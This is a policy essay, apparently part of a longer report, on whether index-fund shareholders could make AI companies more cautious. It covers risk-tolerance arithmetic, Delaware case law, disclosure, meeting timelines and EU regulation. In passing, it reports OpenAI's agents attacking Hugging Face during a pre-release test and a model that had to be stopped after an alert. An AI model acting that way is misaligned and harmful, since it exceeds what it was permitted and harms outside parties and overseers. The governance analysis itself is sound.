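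A patient investor could also have accepted the cost of the delay. Six weeks of the commitments due in the first year come to about $8 billion, but Anthropic could still use most of the computing power to serve customers and run smaller experiments. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

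A harder test would be a year-long delay during which customers left for a competitor and Anthropic asked its suppliers for new credit. Public shareholders still could not vote the directors out, but founders and employees would see their own shares lose value, and together they could overrule the Trust.

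## Whether shareholders would want caution and could act in time

Outside shareholders cannot elect most of the board at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if they could, as they already can at Microsoft, they would make AI safer only if they preferred caution to profit and could replace directors before those directors approved something disastrous. Some legal scholars argue that big investors have a financial reason to restrain dangerous companies, because they also own what those companies might damage. The scholars made this argument about climate change and banking, but it applies readily to AI.

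### The case for relying on diversified shareholders

A diversified shareholder owns part of most large companies, often through index funds. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that such a shareholder gains from restraining one company if the loss on its shares in that company is smaller than the benefit to its other holdings. Condon imagines BlackRock forcing Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%. If their share prices fell by 20%, BlackRock's holdings in them would lose $6.3 billion. But a standard model of climate economics suggests that the cuts would spare BlackRock's whole portfolio $9.7 billion of damage, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

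Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, reaches a similar conclusion from portfolio theory, the branch of finance behind index funds. Owning hundreds of companies protects investors against the failure of any one of them, but not against systematic risk, which affects all companies at once. Gordon therefore thinks index funds should concentrate on reducing systematic risk.

In one of Gordon's examples, the managers of a large bank resist activist investors who want it to take bigger risks. An index fund may do better to support the managers, because the collapse of one such bank can cause losses across a whole portfolio, as Lehman Brothers' did in 2008. An AI company that might cause a disaster resembles this bank more than it resembles an oil company, because no single oil company can cause a climate disaster.

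Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and the whole stock market, including that company, is worth $100 trillion. Releasing a risky model will add $0.2 trillion to the company's value if nothing goes wrong. If it causes a disaster, the market will lose $30 trillion, including the company's entire value. For an owner who gains *G* if the release goes well and loses *L* if it causes a disaster, the release is worthwhile on average if the probability of disaster is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

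- Owner of the company alone: 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 16.7%
- Owner of the whole market: 0.2 ÷ 30.2 = 0.66%
- Everyone, if the total harm is $300 trillion: 0.2 ÷ 300.2 = 0.07%

Someone who owns a tiny share of the market should accept the same maximum risk as someone who owns all of it, because the gain and the loss shrink in proportion. A saver with a broad index fund should therefore object to any risk above 0.66%, while a founder whose whole fortune is in the company would accept a risk 25 times as large. On these figures, moving votes from founders to index funds would make AI companies far more cautious.

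### Harm that shareholders do not bear

The company's owner can tolerate such a high risk because limited liability prevents shareholders from losing more than their shares are worth. In the example, the owner loses $1 trillion and other investors lose $29 trillion. The problem is worse at a smaller company. If a start-up worth $0.1 trillion could gain the same $0.2 trillion, its owner would accept a risk of up to 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 67%. Lawsuits would not deter either owner much, since neither company could pay for damage many times its own value.

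Diversified shareholders bear more of the harm than undiversified ones because their other shares fall too, but they still don't bear most of it. If the chance of disaster were 0.3%, an owner of the whole market would expect to gain $199 billion from the release and lose $90 billion. That owner would approve it, even though the expected harm to everyone would be $900 billion.

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023) examines whether index funds would protect the climate and shows how much of the world lies outside their portfolios. Listed companies account for just over a quarter of American output. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but supply only 8% of the revenue of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. If a disaster mainly hurt people in those regions, index funds would lose relatively little.

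Tallarita adds that a policy can be good for large companies and bad for everyone else. With AI, the obvious example is employment. If a new model let companies replace a tenth of their staff, profits and share prices might rise while millions of people lost their incomes. Gordon concedes that savers have interests apart from their portfolios, and that a portfolio's value barely reflects the interests of people who own few shares or none.

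Investors also give less weight to distant harm. Tallarita calculates that an index fund owning 1% of the world economy would pay $809 million in 2023 to secure a $1 trillion benefit in 2150 if it discounted the future at 2% a year. At 7%, which is closer to the stock market's rate, it would pay only $2 million. Discounting weakens the case for caution about AI much less if the danger is near. Even at 7%, a $30 trillion loss five years from now is equivalent to a $21 trillion loss today.

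A fund manager also runs many funds whose investors have different interests. Tallarita simulates a cut in emissions that costs oil companies $1 trillion and adds $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies. State Street's large S&P 500 fund gains $2.6 billion, but its much smaller energy fund loses $4.2 billion. The manager has a duty to the investors in each fund, although it usually votes all the funds' shares the same way. A delay at an AI company could benefit savers in a broad index fund at the expense of those in a technology fund, who might move their money elsewhere.

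### Uncertain dangers and shared gains

Condon could estimate the damage from emissions with an established economic model, but no model of AI disasters is as well established. An investor who owns the whole market needs to know whether the risk is above or below 0.66%, and nobody can measure such a small chance of something that has never happened. Even if two investors own the same shares and care equally about losing money, one who puts the risk at 0.1% will approve the release and one who puts it at 2% will refuse.

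An investor who thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right should still refuse, because their average is 1.05%, which is above the limit. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for caution as long as investors take the higher estimate seriously, but a company that wants to go ahead can usually find experts who sincerely believe the lower one.

Another difficulty is that the example counts only the AI company's own gain. Other companies may profit from using the model, and a diversified shareholder owns shares in those too. The table keeps the possible loss at $30 trillion and varies the gain to the whole market.

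| Gain to the whole market if nothing goes wrong | Largest risk its owner would accept |
|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | 0.66% |
| $2 trillion | 6.3% |
| $6 trillion | 16.7% |
| $10 trillion | 25% |

If the gain is $6 trillion, a shareholder who owns the whole market is no more cautious than one who owns only the AI company. If the gain is larger, the diversified shareholder would accept more risk than a founder who considered only the company's own profit. This seriously weakens the case for relying on diversified shareholders, because people who expect AI to transform the economy expect gains of at least $6 trillion.

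Delaying a model's release for more tests gives up only part of the gain from releasing it. Suppose six months of testing would reduce the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. An investor who owned the whole market would avoid an expected loss of $150 billion, and should agree to wait if the delay costs the market less than that. An investor who owned only the company would avoid an expected loss of $5 billion. The public as a whole would avoid an expected loss of $1.5 trillion, so even diversified shareholders would reject many delays that would benefit the public.

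### What directors owe to diversified shareholders

Delaware's Court of Chancery has ruled that directors do not, by default, have to protect their shareholders' other investments. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the company's directors, arguing that they had raised Meta's profits in ways that harmed the wider economy, and so the portfolios of its mostly diversified shareholders. The court dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster 2024). It held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, although a company could adopt a different rule in its charter.

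CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees with the result but argues that directors may still take their shareholders' other holdings into account. Boards already do this in small ways, often adopting the governance rules that index funds prefer even if they think other rules would suit their own company better. A board would therefore probably be safe from a lawsuit whether it delayed a dangerous model for the sake of diversified shareholders or refused to do so.

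### Shareholders' ethical preferences

Shareholders might want caution even if it cost them money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) point out that the people who ultimately own companies care about more than money. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 of pollution might well want a company to do the same. Hart and Zingales therefore propose that companies and fund managers follow their investors' preferences, and that shareholders vote on company policy.

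The usual reply comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that companies should make money within the law and leave good causes to individuals. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where a shareholder can donate as easily as the company can, but not for harm that people cannot undo. For example, if Walmart's shareholders worry about mass shootings, Walmart may do more good by not selling high-capacity magazines than by selling them and giving the profit to gun control campaigns. The same applies to a dangerous AI model, because shareholders could not use their dividends to reverse a disaster.

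In their model, each shareholder gives harm to other people some weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means caring about a stranger's dollar as much as one's own. The shareholder votes for the safer option if that weight is greater than the profit it gives up divided by the harm it prevents. For someone who owns shares only in the AI company from the example, the calculation at two levels of risk is:

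- At a 1% risk, the release has an expected profit of $188 billion and an expected harm to others of $2,990 billion. A weight above 0.06 is enough to vote against it.
- At a 0.1% risk, the expected profit is $199 billion and the expected harm is $299 billion. A vote against requires a weight above 0.66.

Even fairly selfish shareholders would therefore oppose a 1% risk, if they believed the estimate and voted as though their vote would decide the result. Hart and Zingales assume that people vote this way, because a vote makes no difference otherwise. But most savers never see the ballot, and the fund managers who vote for them don't know how much those savers care about strangers.

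Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, later cited a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including some demands that might reduce a company's market value. The largest fund managers have since become much less willing to support such proposals. By the estimates given earlier, outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta voted down every AI proposal in 2026, and Tesla's shareholders approved Elon Musk's award without any condition on safety. These votes do not suggest that investors would give up much profit for caution. But none of them was about a model that might cause a disaster, and many reflect the choices of fund managers rather than savers.

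### Shareholders who own rival AI companies

AI companies often justify moving fast by saying they fear a competitor will build advanced AI first. An index fund also owns many of the competitors, so it has less to gain from a race. In Gordon's example, if Burger King improves its operations, it will mostly take customers from McDonald's, and a fund that holds both will gain little. Suppose $0.15 trillion of the AI company's $0.2 trillion gain comes at the expense of listed rivals. The whole market then gains only $0.05 trillion, and the largest risk that an owner of the whole market should accept falls from 0.66% to 0.17%.

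Fund managers who want caution could oppose pay plans that reward executives for beating rivals. Condon cites several studies that found companies are less likely to pay managers this way if they share more of their owners with their competitors. Fund managers could also ask all the developers for the same tests before release.

A shareholder request to slow down would work only if it covered enough of the industry. Gordon discusses an objection by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock to a similar plan for oil: if shareholders made ExxonMobil produce less, other companies, including state-owned ones, might produce more. Likewise, if shareholders slowed the listed AI developers, private and state-backed ones might catch up. Tallarita notes that the Chinese government owns 85% of the Chinese companies on Fortune's list of the world's 500 largest, so foreign fund managers have little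 hope of influencing them. At most of the leading American developers, founders or mission guardians could also refuse the request.

Competition law is another obstacle, and Texas and other states have sued the fund managers under it over coal. Gordon's defence is that each manager would make its own decision, and that preventing an economic disaster helps consumers and workers as well as shareholders. This is convincing if investors ask every developer for the same safety test, but less so if they ask all of them to release fewer models, because scarcity could also raise prices. Hart and Zingales warn that managers who maximise the combined value of rival companies may be able to exploit a joint monopoly without any agreement.

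Someone also has to start the campaign. Coffee's *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism* explains that hedge funds are badly suited to campaigns against systematic risk, because their small portfolios don't include enough of the companies that would benefit. Index funds do own those companies, but they earn too little in fees to pay for much research, and they rarely start campaigns.

Gordon suggests that index fund managers could mostly respond to other shareholders' proposals and state in advance which ones they would support. A pension fund or nonprofit could then draft a proposal on testing AI models with some confidence of winning the managers' votes. In a later reply to Kahan and Rock, Gordon (2023) acknowledged that present institutions and politics limit how deeply fund managers can engage with the sources of systematic risk. The SEC's February 2025 guidance made such engagement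 riskier for them.

### How fast shareholders can act

Even shareholders who agreed on what they wanted would need months to change a board, while the decisions that worry them can take days or hours.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Replacing most of a staggered board | Two annual meetings |
| Engine No. 1's public campaign at ExxonMobil | Almost six months |
| Anthropic's postponement of its next main training run | At least six weeks |
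| OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model in its research on more capable ones | 14 days |
| OpenAI's September incident, from the first alert until someone stopped the model | Under three hours |

Suppose a listed developer holds its annual meeting in late May. If its calendar resembles ExxonMobil's in 2021, a shareholder who wants to replace directors must nominate candidates around the end of January. The company could finish training a model in February, use it internally in March and start selling it in April. Shareholders who learned of a danger in March would have missed the nomination deadline for that year's meeting and would have to wait 14 months for the next meeting. By then the company might have replaced the model several times.

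Shareholders who focused on releases would miss the dangers that come earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had put the models on sale. A developer may also use a new model to write code and design its successor, which it can do without launching a product or announcing anything to investors.

Shareholders can sometimes get results without a vote. Condon counts 38 climate proposals in 2017 and 39 in 2019 that shareholders withdrew before the meeting, which usually means the company had agreed to something they wanted. But these negotiations also follow the annual meeting calendar, and they begin only after a shareholder notices a problem. Selling shares is faster, but index funds cannot do it, and a lower share price does not stop a training run.

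Shareholder votes are better suited to decisions that last for years, such as who sits on the board, how executives earn bonuses, and whether a safety committee can halt training as well as releases. Directors elected in May can stop a model in November without consulting shareholders again. Shareholders can therefore still influence urgent decisions, provided that they choose the right directors before they know what the danger will be.

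### What shareholders are told

To choose those directors well, shareholders need to know how the company handles danger. The shareholders of a listed AI company generally learn:

- who the directors are, which committees they sit on and how the company pays its executives
- the company's financial results, with general warnings about its risks
- the safety policies it has published, and any test results it chooses to publish with a model

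They do not generally learn:

- test results for models that the company has not released, even if its staff already use them
- what engineers have warned their managers about
- which safety decisions reached the board, and whether any director objected
- how close the company came to stopping a release

Outsiders still don't know, for example, which models OpenAI's safety committee asked the company to delay. OpenAI told the public about the attack on Hugging Face more than three weeks after its staff linked suspicious activity to a test.

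Gordon wants index fund managers to support more detailed disclosure of systematic risks, so that share prices reflect those risks and companies have a reason to reduce them. *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship* (2024) describes a related argument that disclosure about a company's effects on the wider economy might help fund managers find the companies they should restrain.

Disclosing a danger may not lower the share price of the company that creates it. Suppose the company in the earlier example publishes a convincing estimate that its new model has a 5% chance of causing the disaster. If investors expect the release to go ahead, they should value the company at 95% of $1.2 trillion, or $1.14 trillion, so its shares would rise by 14%. The rest of the market would lose 5% of $29 trillion, or $1.45 trillion. The disclosure would give diversified shareholders a reason to intervene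 while raising the value of the executives' own shares in the company.

### The case for regulation

Because shareholders bear so little of the harm and act so slowly, many critics would rely on the law instead. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) examines the idea that corporate leaders will look after workers, customers and the public if the law gives them the freedom to do so. It calls this idea inadequate and "substantially counterproductive", arguing that it would raise false hopes and so delay the laws and regulations that could really protect people.

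Tallarita also worries that relying on index funds could weaken support for regulation, though the evidence is mixed. In an experiment he cites, conservatives and moderates who read about companies' efforts on climate change became more supportive of cutting emissions in general, but less concerned about climate change and less supportive of some kinds of regulation. Voters who believed that shareholders were keeping AI companies in check might similarly see less need for a law.

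Laster also thought company law was the wrong tool. If Delaware made directors answer for harm to the whole economy, he wrote, companies that disagreed could incorporate in another state. Tesla and SpaceX showed how easily a company can leave when they moved to Texas in 2024. A law that applies wherever a company sells its products is much harder to avoid.

The European Union's AI Act is such a law. Since 2 August 2026 it has let the European Commission, the EU's executive body, evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale in the EU, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not a founder controls the company.

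A fine of 3% of annual revenue might not deter a company from a very profitable release. For Meta, that would be about $6.5 billion, while the company in the worked example stood to gain $200 billion. The power to keep a model off the European market is a stronger deterrent, but it does little about models that only a company's own staff use. The Act exempts much research and testing before a model goes on the market.

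Regulators have some of the same weaknesses as shareholders. They depend on companies for most of their information, they struggle to hire people who understand the newest models, and they can take months to reach a decision. Delaware's attorney general took a year to review OpenAI's reorganisation. Hart and Zingales doubt that the political process is efficient, and add that some standards are hard to write into regulation. It would be hard, for example, to write a rule against a danger that nobody has yet identified.

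Still, unlike any outside shareholder, a regulator can demand unpublished test results, hire experts without worrying about the effect on fund fees, and forbid a particular release. Governments can also act quickly when they choose to, as the Trump administration did over the launch of GPT-5.6. And regulators can consider harm to people who own no shares, although politics may keep them from acting on it.

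The financial columnist Matt Levine, responding to a draft of Tallarita's article, wrote that if governments won't deal with climate change, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. Tallarita agrees that private efforts have a role but thinks political failures don't justify relying too heavily on them. His article mentions some evidence that companies reduced their emissions after the three largest index fund managers bought more of their shares. He suspects that investors were partly anticipating regulation. If so, shareholder pressure works best when companies expect a law.

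Shareholders can help bring about such a law. Condon describes a 2018 campaign in which 74 investors asked 14 high-emission companies to disclose their lobbying spending, with particular attention to groups that fought climate rules. Investors could make the same request of AI companies that lobby against safety laws. They would not need to see secret test results or judge whether a model was safe, and passing a law usually takes long enough for an annual vote to matter.
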